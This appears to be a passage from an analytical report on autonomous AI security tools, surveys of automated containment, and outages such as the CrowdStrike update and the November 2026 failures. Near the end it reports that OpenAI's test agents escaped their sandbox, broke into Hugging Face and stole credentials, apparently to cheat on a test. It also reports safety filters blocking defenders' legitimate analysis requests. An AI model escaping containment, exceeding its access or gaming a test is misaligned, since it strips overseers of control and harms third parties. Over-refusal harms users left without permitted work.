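The surveys may also undercount autonomous action. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology company Dariel quoted by IT-Online, points out that firewalls and playbooks have acted without approval for years. Respondents may not count these when asked about AI. Some may not know what their software can do, because suppliers can turn on automatic containment for every customer. Microsoft describes one of its containment features as "on-by-default". When the feature classifies a user's account as compromised, it cuts that user's connections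 to the organisation's other computers, even if the user is an administrator. A customer who never changed the setting might wrongly report that the AI waits for approval.

Many organisations are deliberately limiting automation. In Darktrace's survey, 74 per cent said they were limiting the AI's autonomy until it could explain its output better. In Kai's survey, 52 per cent named lack of trust in automated decisions as the biggest obstacle to more automation. In TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, a product chief at the security supplier Mondoo says customers keep automatic repair "on a tight leash" or only let it observe. The reason they usually give him is fear of what happens if something goes wrong. This is one supplier's impression, but it fits the survey results.

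### Successes without a count of mistakes

Suppliers are in the best position to count automatic actions, because their software records them. Microsoft reported around 2024 that it had disabled and contained 120,000 compromised user accounts in six months and saved more than 180,000 devices. It had reported earlier that automatic containment saved 91 per cent of targeted devices from being encrypted by ransomware.

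None of these three figures measures the software's mistakes. Calling the 120,000 accounts "compromised" assumes that the software was right about every one. If it was wrong about 1 per cent, 1,200 people lost access to their accounts by mistake. The 91 per cent covers only devices that an attacker targeted, so computers that the software disconnected by mistake would not affect it. Microsoft also claimed that a customer's likelihood of suffering such encryption had fallen "by 300%", but a likelihood can't fall by more than 100 per cent.

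The missing denominator is the total number of containment actions, right and wrong. Dividing the wrong actions by that total gives the chance that a particular action was a mistake. A supplier could choose a more flattering denominator, such as the number of accounts it protects. Suppose it protects ten million accounts and disables 10,000 of them, 5,000 by mistake. It could truthfully report that it had wrongly disabled only 0.05 per cent of accounts, although half of its actions were wrong. To measure how well the software stops attacks, a buyer would also need the number of attacks it missed, which may be unknown to both the supplier and the customer.

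Microsoft says it tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely, deploys them gradually and has experts review what they do. It aims to keep false positives "low" and says the customer's security team can undo every automatic action. These precautions are sensible, and gradual release addresses the danger of sending a faulty change to everybody at once. But Microsoft doesn't give a figure for "low", and undoing an action doesn't recover any work lost because of it.

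The number of reversals would be a useful but imperfect estimate of the number of mistakes. A security team may restore a disabled account because the software was wrong, or because there was a real intruder and the team has since changed the password. Some mistakes may never lead to a reversal, for example if the software disables an account that nobody uses. A supplier would therefore have to publish the reason for each reversal and have someone check a random sample of the actions that were not reversed.

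Slankamenac says in IT-Online that business leaders should accept that "maybe one or two percent" of immediate actions will be false positives that someone has to reverse by hand. He gives no data, and the figure is an architect's opinion about what to tolerate. If it were also an accurate estimate, it would justify a lot of autonomy. Under the decision rule in the theory section, an agent that is right 98 per cent of the time should act unless a mistake does more than 49 times the harm that a correct action prevents. The language models in Barnes's simulation did far worse, though those results don't give an error rate for deployed products.

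Published figures on speed are also incomplete. Slankamenac says an agent can isolate a laptop "within seconds" when the evidence is clear, and Microsoft says its containment is immediate, but neither gives a distribution of measured times. Kohgadai reports that 72 per cent of AI users estimated they had cut the time they take to investigate an alert by at least a quarter, but this does not measure the time between an attack and its containment.

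Operators could measure mistakes themselves, but few appear to. In Bromiley's survey, 45 per cent tracked the time and money that AI saved, 25 per cent tracked the share of real threats it caught, and only 17 per cent tracked its false-positive rate. Crowley found that the measure security operations centres most commonly reported was the number of incidents handled, as it had been for ten years. A team that wrongly disconnects 50 servers and investigates each case could look more productive by that measure.

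Operators' reports suggest that errors are common. About two thirds of Bromiley's respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9 per cent said it had done so more than 20 times. These answers also lack a denominator. Twenty bad recommendations would be very few for a team that checks 100 alerts a day, or about 36,500 a year. But respondents could count only the errors they had noticed.

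Among Kohgadai's AI users, 30 per cent said the AI's verdicts agreed with an experienced analyst's at least 90 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent put agreement at 50 to 69 per cent. Disagreement doesn't always mean the AI was wrong, since analysts make mistakes too, as Bono's trial showed. Fifty-seven per cent of the users required a person to review every verdict before closing an alert. Nineteen per cent relied on the supplier's accuracy figures, in some cases alongside other checks.

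### Why organisations feel pressure to automate

The best figures on the pressure to make security systems autonomous come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which analyses more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, mostly from data covering October 2024 to November 2025. Excluding breaches that began with an employee's error or misuse of access, attackers most often got in by exploiting a software flaw, which they did in 31 per cent of cases. Stolen or misused passwords, previously the most common route, accounted for 13 per cent.

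Defenders meanwhile fell behind with repairs. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of these in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Security teams seem to have fixed about as many flaws as before, but the typical organisation had 50 per cent more of them to fix. An organisation with 100 flaws in the first year and 150 in the second would have fixed 38 and then 39. This is only a rough check, because it combines a median with an overall share.

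These numbers are a reason to repair flaws faster, and suppliers use them to argue for it. Jones, an adviser at the security company Tanium, cites both the 31 and the 26 per cent in an article that recommends autonomous IT operations. Tenable (2026), which sells software for managing flaws, contributed some of the underlying data and reaches a similar conclusion. Verizon itself asks for "refinement, not revolution". Faster patching wouldn't prevent every breach in the 31 per cent, because some attackers exploit flaws before a patch exists.

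The figures also do not show that software should install patches without approval. When a repair takes 43 days, waiting an hour for approval adds little. The problem is the number of repairs, and an organisation can reduce the work on each one by letting software write the patch, test it and prepare the installation for a person to approve. For many small repairs on unimportant machines, even that approval may not be worth the time.

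The case is stronger for autonomous containment, where delays are shorter but matter more. Kohgadai cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that criminals take 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they control to another, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. In Kohgadai's own survey, an alert waited an average of 55 minutes before an analyst picked it up, and a thorough investigation took another 75. By then, the average intruder would have had more than an hour and a half on other machines. The comparison probably exaggerates the delay for serious attacks, because teams pick up their most alarming alerts first.

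Many alerts never reach an analyst. Kohgadai's respondents left an average of 28 per cent uninvestigated, and 60 per cent of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter. According to CIO Dive, the organisations in the North American survey received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated only 37 per cent. The median in Kohgadai's survey was about 100 alerts a day. The surveys may have covered different kinds of organisations or defined alerts differently, so neither gives a reliable estimate of the workload across the industry.

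### How many customers share a supplier

Whether 10,000 organisations could make the same mistake on the same day depends partly on how many suppliers and models they use. Microsoft says it has the largest share of the world market for software that protects individual computers and phones, but that share could be anything from a modest fraction to a majority.

Bromiley asked which AI tools organisations used for cybersecurity. Microsoft Copilot was the most common at 53 per cent, followed by ChatGPT at 42 per cent and Google's security tools at 37 per cent. About a third used models they had built themselves, and a similar share used open-source tools. Respondents could choose several answers, so these are not market shares. Copilot and ChatGPT also overlap, because Microsoft has built much of Copilot on the OpenAI models that run ChatGPT. Between 53 and 95 per cent of respondents used at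 least one of the two, depending on how many used both.

But using ChatGPT to explain a log entry does not let it disconnect a server. The risk of common-cause failure depends on which supplier's software can disconnect a customer's machines and which model, if any, makes that decision. Neither Microsoft's claim nor Bromiley's ranking shows either. To find out, a regulator could ask each large bank, hospital group and utility which supplier can act on its systems without approval, then ask the suppliers which models they use.

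Other survey results suggest that reliance on suppliers is widespread and possibly growing. Crowley found that the most common approach to AI, chosen by 38 per cent, was to use suppliers' products without customising them. In Darktrace's survey, 85 per cent preferred to buy new security operations capabilities as a managed service, in which an outside company operates them. If one such company uses the same agent for hundreds of customers, changing a single setting may affect them all. Building an alternative is difficult. Among AI users in Kohgadai's survey who had tried to build their own tools, nearly half had abandoned or replaced them, or never put them to use, though Prophet Security benefits from reporting this.

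Customers also seem to be checking their suppliers less. Bromiley reports that 47 per cent of organisations trusted suppliers to manage their own AI risks without an audit, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet 69 per cent said they carried out AI-specific assessments of suppliers and other third parties. Some organisations must have given both answers, and Bromiley suspects their assessments are little more than forms.

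### Who gains and who bears the errors

The surveys cover large organisations best. Darktrace's sample included nobody from an organisation with fewer than 500 staff, and every company in Kai's sample had revenue of at least $500 million. Crowley surveyed people who work in security monitoring and operations, which leaves out the many small businesses where nobody has that job. The 14 and 32 per cent figures therefore can't be applied to small organisations such as village schools or family firms.

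Small organisations could gain a great deal from an agent that acts alone. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff, and 18 per cent of the security operations centres in Kohgadai's survey had fewer than five. Verizon finds that ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can demand payment, affects small organisations disproportionately. An agent that disconnects an infected computer at night, when no analyst is on duty, might save such a business.

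The same shortage of staff makes a mistake harder to correct. Microsoft says a customer's security team can undo every action, but this assurance is less useful to a customer without a security team. If the agent wrongly disables a company's payroll account on a Friday evening, a bank's night shift may restore it within minutes, while a small business may not find out until Monday. Comparing the harm from errors would require data on how long each kind of customer takes to reverse them, which none of these surveys or supplier figures includes.

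The benefit of automatic patching also depends on how attackers get in. Attackers exploited software flaws to get in in 34 per cent of the breaches Verizon recorded in education and 20 per cent of those in healthcare, so automatic patching may do more for schools than for hospitals. Hospitals have also long had a problem with staff mistakes, such as sending records to the wrong person, which patching doesn't prevent. The comparison is tentative because, as Verizon warns, reporting rules and sample sizes differ between industries.

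When a hospital's agent disconnects the wrong system, patients may suffer more than the hospital. Pupils, customers and employees are in a similar position. They benefit when the agent keeps criminals away from their data, but they have no say over its settings and often can't tell that an agent caused the disruption. The surveys all covered security staff and executives, but none covered the people whose accounts the software had disabled, so they can't show how many of those people were innocent, how long they waited for access, or whether they lost pay.

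Lockouts may also affect the same people repeatedly, as rejections did in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation. A nurse who works nights and uses several shared computers may look more like an intruder than an accountant who logs in at nine from the same desk. A supplier could test for this by comparing wrongful lockouts across occupations and working hours.

Monitoring is another burden on employees, because an agent can recognise unusual behaviour only by recording what people usually do. Some monitoring also examines the content of their work. Data-loss prevention software checks whether staff are sending confidential material outside the organisation, and Verizon analysed 858,440 events in which such software had flagged data going to generative AI tools. Source code was the most common material. Verizon also reports that 45 per cent of employees regularly used AI on company devices,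 up from 15 per cent a year earlier, and that 67 per cent of users did so through non-company accounts. Such figures depend on employers monitoring what their staff do on those devices.

Employers have a legitimate reason to monitor how employees use AI, since an employee who pastes secret code into a public chatbot may expose the whole company. In Bromiley's survey, 52 per cent of organisations planned to see more of where people use AI, the most common change planned. But Verizon counted 858,440 events, not employees, and didn't separate harmful disclosures from harmless ones. Verizon also doesn't report what happened to the people involved, some of whom may have faced discipline over a false positive.

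## Case reports: protective changes that stopped services

Suppliers rarely publish how often their security software acts wrongly, but they usually have to explain a failure that stops banks and airlines. CrowdStrike, which sells software that detects and blocks attacks, explained one in 2024. Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave explanations after a run of outages in November 2026. These accounts describe single failures in far more detail than a survey can, but they can't show how often protective changes go wrong, because nobody investigates the changes that work.

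### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's customers run a program called a sensor on each of their computers. In 2024, they could delay installing a new version until others had tried it. But CrowdStrike also sent out small files that set which behaviour the sensor looked for, and these went automatically to all customers, including those who delayed new versions.

One of these files, Channel File 291, described ways attackers misuse a Windows feature that lets programs exchange data. CrowdStrike had added this kind of detection in February 2024. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the update of 19 July contained 21 fields, while the sensor expected 20. The mismatch had done no harm until then because earlier updates had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so the sensor did not look up a value. The July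 update replaced the wildcard with a specific criterion. The sensor tried to compare it with a 21st value, read past the end of its data and crashed.

Several checks could have caught the fault. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program that approved updates also expected 21 values, so the file passed. The sensor didn't check that a value existed before reading it. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* notes that the tests used a wildcard in the last field, so they never reached the code that failed. Several updates in April had worked, but they also had wildcards in that field.

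The sensor runs inside the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer, as CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) confirms. The same kind of error in an ordinary program would have closed only that program. The sensor also loads while Windows is starting, so many computers crashed again at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this mainly helped computers that had not yet loaded it. Some of the others downloaded a corrected file between crashes. For the rest, someone had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted, they first needed its 48-digit recovery key.

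Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, less than 1 per cent of those in use. Many belonged to organisations that other people rely on. The Spokesman-Review's *Trading disrupted, bankers go home after outages sweep globe* reported that bank staff from Hong Kong to London could not log in and that Norway's central bank had to hold an auction by email and phone. The outage also disrupted airlines and health-care systems.

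Ten days later, about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again, according to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). This is close to normal, since the number online usually varies by about 1 per cent. But the 99 per cent includes sensors on computers that never crashed, so more than 1 per cent of the crashed computers may still have been offline.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the sensor check for missing ones, as The Hacker News (2024) reports. The company also widened its tests, began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. The losses led to lawsuits, but few dispute the technical cause.

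The case is strong evidence that defensive software can produce common-cause failure, because customers with little else in common had computers crash within the same 78 minutes. It doesn't show how well an AI agent recognises an attack, since people wrote the faulty update and an automatic system delivered it without any AI making a decision. A faulty model or setting for autonomous agents could spread the same way and last longer, because it could be harder to notice than a crashed computer. For example, an update that made every agent slightly too likely to disable accounts might look like a rise in attacks for days.

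### Six outages in six days

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, technology failures disrupted email, flights, payments and an intelligence agency's internal network. The last column of the table rates the evidence for each stated cause.

| Organisation | Date in November | Effect | Stated cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–14 | Outlook, Teams and other services failed worldwide | A defect in a July software change, exposed by heavy traffic and reduced capacity | Strong: a detailed report, though by the company itself |
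| FAA | 13 | Flights stopped nationwide for about four and a half hours | A contractor's faulty installation of network equipment | Fairly strong: preliminary findings presented to Congress |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | Payments and account access slowed for hours | A software bug, which an FBI official traced to a release that day | Moderate for the release, weak for any link to security patches |
| United Airlines | 16 | About 150 flights delayed | A technology failure, with no detailed explanation | Weak |
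| NSA | 17 | Classified internal network went offline | Systems failed to restart properly after a security patch | Fairly strong: a named senior official, but no technical report |
| Apple | 17 | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services disrupted | An internal update | Moderate: a short company statement |

The figures for United and the accounts of Apple's outage come from Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued* adds that United's failure affected the apps pilots use to communicate.

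Microsoft's gateway servers receive users' requests and pass them on to services such as Outlook. In July, Microsoft began installing a defective fix on these servers. The defect could make a server stop responding under certain kinds of load, according to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*. On 12 November, Teams traffic had moved to the gateway that also handled email, nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and North American demand was at its peak. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, citing Microsoft's full account of 20 November, reports that the outage began at 16:20 UTC. Microsoft declared it over almost 36 hours later.

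A technician from L3Harris, an FAA contractor, was replacing an ageing copper connection with fibre in El Dorado, Arkansas. He failed to install the new device on 21 October and tried again on 13 November. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a fault in the fibre line, which the technician did not know about, had prevented the router from configuring itself. The technician forced the change through, and a flood of signals spread from a backup copper line across the network.

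MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that older equipment became unstable as 1,000 connection attempts arrived every four to five seconds. The problem affected 17 of the 22 centres that control traffic between airports. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

L3Harris and the device's manufacturer still disagree about who is to blame. L3Harris points to an incompatibility between two types of router. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that the manufacturer's chief executive said the device worked as L3Harris had configured it, with an unneeded feature switched on. Whichever is right, the work was to replace an old line, not to apply a security patch.

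### From a known weakness to an urgent patch

The claim that AI was behind the outages begins with two flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. When PHP runs out of memory while handling a request, it abandons the request and starts to clean up. During the clean-up it can treat half-built data as complete, and an attacker who arranges that data in the right way can make the server run commands without needing a password.

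Some of this was known before AI was involved. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers had known of the problem but had not considered it urgent. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* relays that people had judged some of the underlying faults too complex to exploit. AI models helped researchers turn them into a working attack.

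OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026) gives a timeline. Ryan Austin of the security firm Calif found several routes of attack on 1 August, and Calif warned PHP's maintainers on 11 August. Another firm, Wiz, independently found the first flaw on 19 August. The maintainers worked on a patch in private for two months, until technical details leaked on 20 October. They released the patch the next day, a day earlier than planned, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*.

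Attackers were already trying to use the flaws. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and later millions. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told organisations to patch at once or take their systems offline. On 26 October it gave federal civilian agencies three days to finish. The British government took 32 of its services offline, largely as a precaution.

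The NSA's outage came almost four weeks after the patch. The agency called it a "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance. On the same day, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that systems had not come back as expected after PHP patching. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several unnamed sources agreed. The two explanations are compatible if the NSA had scheduled the patching. Clayton dated the PHP update only imprecisely, to about ten days earlier. The NSA has not said which patch was involved, or whether the patch was faulty or the old systems couldn't restart.

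### Conflicting explanations

Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that the NSA's outage was the only one that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI. The case for linking other outages to AI depends mostly on private conversations. The *Washington Sun* cited three people familiar with those conversations as saying that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress about urgent fixes for flaws that AI had identified. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a congressional official's explanation that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle.

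A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner gave the same explanation, telling Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) that botched patches had contributed to both the NSA's outage and the "banking outages". Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so his staff may have heard this from the same people who told the *Washington Sun*. Many news reports repeat the claim, but it may come from only a few conversations.

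JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems" and said it had found no evidence that the problem was "cyber-related", according to *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions* in The Business Times. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official who traced the problem to that day's software release. These statements and the private account could all be true, since the release may have contained urgent security fixes, one of which had a bug, and "cyber-related" may have meant only an attack. But unless the bank publishes what was in the release, the link to AI-found flaws rests on what executives reportedly said.

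The banks' motives also varied with the audience. An executive questioned by Congress may prefer to blame a flood of patches rather than the bank's own testing, while a bank addressing its customers has to reassure them. It is unclear how many banks had a fault of their own. Customers of several banks complained, but JPMorgan said other banks were affected only through their transactions with it, and US Bank said its own systems were not "directly impacted".

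Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave more than one explanation for the outages. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin told Fox News on 16 November that he believed the cause was "the SI", the administration's term for advanced AI. His source was a technology industry contact he wouldn't name. In the same interview he called the incidents "all individually unrelated". The next day he told reporters that organisations were putting new technology on top of very old computers. Each statement could be partly right, but none came with evidence about a particular outage.

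Secretary of State Marco Rubio also called the incidents unrelated, while Senator Josh Hawley found a coincidence hard to believe. Press attention may explain part of the apparent cluster. After Microsoft's outage and the ground stop, journalists were looking for more failures, and 150 delayed flights might otherwise have been minor news. A general rush to patch could still have caused some of that week's outages. Testing this would require counting similar outages in ordinary weeks by the same method.

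Official findings since then have weakened the idea of a single cause. Microsoft traces its defect to July, three months before the PHP patch, and Bedford's testimony describes a bad installation. Some doubt remains because the missing 14 per cent of Microsoft's capacity was out of service while the company installed a new version of its software, which might have included urgent fixes. Microsoft doesn't say that it did, and maintains that the missing capacity alone would not have caused the outage. JPMorgan, United, the NSA and Apple had apparently published no comparable technical reports by early December.

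### The role of autonomous software

No evidence shows that an autonomous security agent caused any of these outages. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes. At the FAA, a person forced the change through. The public explanations from JPMorgan, Apple and United are too short to show who or what wrote the faulty software, so AI may have played a part, but there is no evidence that it did. At the NSA, the patch became urgent because AI had helped researchers make the flaw exploitable. There is no report that an agent chose or installed it.

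There is some evidence that people were doing much of the patching. Forlini cites a report that Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that an AI may find a flaw without knowing what else the fix will break, and that the person who approves the fix sees only a recommendation. The problem is plausible, but Shah was not describing a documented event at the NSA or a bank.

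Microsoft's traffic management was the closest thing to an autonomous agent in these cases. It detects a failed server and sends that server's users elsewhere without human approval, though it isn't security software and Microsoft doesn't describe it as AI. This is sensible when a few servers fail, but in November it shifted the load to servers with the same defect, which then failed too.

Suppose there are 100 servers, each able to serve 100 users, and 7,500 users in total. If 14 servers are out of service, the other 86 have about 87 users each. If 12 more fail, the remaining 74 have about 101 each, which is over their limit, and every further failure increases the load on the rest. If all 100 servers had been working at the start, 26 would have to fail before the rest were overloaded. Microsoft's actual defect was more complicated than a limit on users, but the cascade was similar, and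 more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point. A safeguard meant to separate parts of the gateway also failed.

Automation then slowed the recovery. Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they returned, and the automatic recovery system was not designed for a failure this large. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists five recovery steps for each server, including two restarts. Blowers, Harney and Wehner imagined a case in which each network gateway's response to a surge is reasonable, but the combined responses make an emergency worse. Microsoft's outage is a similar real case, though it involved one company's servers rather than many companies' agents.

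### Patching fast or waiting

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that rapid patching caused the outages at the NSA and the banks, but argues that AI may still have prevented a bigger problem, because attackers would otherwise have been the first to find the PHP flaws and a later one in Java. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance makes a similar argument in Forlini's article, comparing patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

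The PHP timeline gives this argument some support. Wiz found the first flaw within three weeks of Calif, and Austin said he had used no models or tools that others couldn't get. If two research teams could do this in one month, criminals might have done it soon afterwards. The attacks before the announcement are weaker support, because the details leaked on 20 October and the attackers may have used the leak rather than found the flaws themselves. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon also detected such attempts and did not know how the attackers had learned of the flaws.

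Nobody can yet compare the harm from the attacks with the harm from the rush to protect against them. It is unclear how many of the millions of attempts succeeded. The PHP Foundation told *WIRED* that it had seen no successful attack by 24 October, while the security firm Patchstack said it had confirmed several incidents. The insurance company Marsh received 105 reports of cyber incidents from clients in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, but did not say how many involved PHP. The harm from the rush is just as uncertain, because it includes the NSA's lost working hours, the services that organisations took offline on purpose, and possibly the disruption at JPMorgan.

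Even so, the decision rule from the theory section helps to show who should patch without waiting for tests. Suppose a day of testing reduces the chance that a patch causes an outage from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If an outage costs $10,000, the test is worth $400. If a break-in costs $490,000, waiting makes sense only when the chance of a break-in that day is below about 0.08 per cent, so the operator of a public website under constant attack should probably patch immediately. If the outage would instead cost $10 million, counting losses to outsiders, the test is worth $400,000, and waiting makes sense when the chance of a break-in that day is below about 82 per cent. That threshold would be lower if the break-in also harmed outsiders.

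How easily an attacker can reach a system matters as much as the harm an outage would cause. CISA advised organisations to begin with internet-facing systems. The NSA's network was internal and classified, so an outsider would have had to get into it before using the PHP flaws. This suggests the NSA had time for more testing, although it may have worried about spies who already had access. It may also have tested the patch thoroughly and still missed the problem.

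An organisation can reduce the danger while it tests the patch. Cloudflare's protective rules blocked known forms of the attack. They were active about nine hours before the announcement and were available to customers on free plans too. Attackers soon varied their requests to get around such rules, so the rules could give organisations more time to test but could not replace the patch. Disconnecting the system is safer. It guarantees an outage, but the organisation can choose when it happens and warn its users.

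Cato also concludes that defenders need continued development of more advanced AI. Better models would help them find flaws, but the bottleneck in November seems to have been testing and installing fixes. Verizon had found that organisations already took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were using. If AI only increases the number of known flaws, the backlog of fixes grows. PHP's maintainers, who had to produce the fix, have one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Two days after the first patch, Cloudflare was warning of a related flaw in the repaired versions.

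### What staged release can prevent

In a staged release, a supplier sends a change to a small group of computers, watches for trouble and then continues to larger groups. A staged release would almost certainly have prevented most of the CrowdStrike outage, because the fault appeared quickly and on every computer of the relevant kind. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the computers that crashed and waited even an hour, it would have noticed the fault after about 85,000 computers failed, instead of 8.5 million. Some customers understood this risk and delayed new sensor versions, but the delay did not apply to this type of file.

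Staged release did not prevent Microsoft's outage. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the July change spread over several weeks without problems and then ran worldwide for more than three months. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on machines with fewer. It did visible harm only under an unusual combination of traffic and reduced capacity, which no practical waiting period would have been sure to include. By then the change was months old, which made it harder to reverse with the usual methods.

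A better protection against such a defect is a permanent limit on how far a failure can spread. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans smaller failure zones and separate blocks of gateway capacity. These could confine a failure to one region or service, although the hidden defect would remain.

The FAA's equipment upgrade was gradual too. L3Harris had installed 400 upgraded routers, of which 69 were operating, in a programme that will cover more than 3,600. The gradual rollout did not help, because a single site could flood the whole network. Staging limits how many sites receive a change, but some changes can affect every other site from one location.

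The NSA's case is harder to judge. Clayton said that some systems had not restarted after patching and that others had failed to hand work over to one another. Patching one computer first might have revealed the restart problem, but not necessarily the failed handovers. A half-finished release could even cause a failed handover if patched and unpatched systems don't work together. The FBI official said that the release at JPMorgan affected only some of the bank's systems, and customers still had hours of trouble.

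The release system can itself fail. In September 2020, Microsoft meant to send an update of its login service to an internal test group that contained no customer data. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* explains that a defect in the release software sent it to every group at once. The automatic reversal also failed because the release system's data was corrupt, so engineers had to restore the service by hand.

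Staging is even harder when a fix is urgent. After the November outage, a Microsoft executive set a goal of safely deploying urgent security fixes worldwide within an hour of detection. In a separate incident, an urgent fix had taken five to six days. An hour allows perhaps three 20-minute stages, enough to catch a fault like CrowdStrike's but not one that appears only at the busiest time of day.

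The developers of open-source software such as PHP can't limit a fix to a few users for long. Anyone can read the corrected code and work out what was wrong with the old version. PHP's maintainers gave Linux distributors the patch in advance, but the leak of 20 October shows how fragile such arrangements are. Each organisation can still patch its computers in stages, but those it patches last remain exposed to an attack that criminals now understand, and reversing a failed patch reopens the flaw.

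## Case reports: dependence on an automated decision or its supplier

The November outages came from faults in software or equipment. Defenders can also lose a working tool when its supplier refuses a request or a government orders the supplier to withdraw it. Both happened to users of leading US language models in the summer of 2026. In the third case, at a school near Baltimore in October 2025, police confronted a pupil over an automatic alarm that reviewers had already cancelled.

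### Hugging Face and the filters

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on the test, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. They stole credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits AI with much of the defence. A language model was sorting the company's security alerts, and connections between those alerts revealed the intrusion. Responders then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct their order, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

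Hugging Face's responders first sent the material to leading commercial models through the suppliers' online services. It contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the safety filters blocked the requests. The responders then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which anyone can download and run without asking the developer. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. They ran the model on Hugging Face's own servers, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

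Hugging Face's account confirms the refusals and the switch but doesn't name the models that refused. Mint, relaying an interview by CNBC, names Anthropic's Fable 5 as one of them. Yacine Jernite, who heads machine learning at Hugging Face, said in that interview that the first attempts were also slower and more expensive. Neither account gives the number of blocked requests or the time lost. Jernite said the team switched "quickly", so the refusals probably did little harm to a company whose business is hosting open models, but a hospital with the same log might have had no other model to switch to.

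According to Hugging Face, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 analysed the log, while the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials. Mint's headline goes further and credits the model with stopping the attack, but nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that it changed a live system by itself. Hugging Face also improved its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the earlier warning may have gone unseen for some time, which could have delayed the response more than the refusals did.

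Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why a filter might block a defender's request. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a few dangerous ones look similar. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Such a filter is itself an automated security decision with a threshold, and many of the requests it wrongly blocks come from defenders. A supplier loses some business when it refuses a defender, but it doesn't bear the losses from the intrusion that continues in the meantime. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* notes that attackers in recent cases had tricked models by posing as defenders, so a supplier can't simply trust users who say they are defenders. Campbell and colleagues had already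 measured refusals of defensive requests among students defending live computers.

OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders do more with its models. An organisation that first applies during an intrusion depends on how quickly the supplier can verify it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month earlier, Anthropic's customers had lost all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong filters and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. According to Fortune (2026), about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme.

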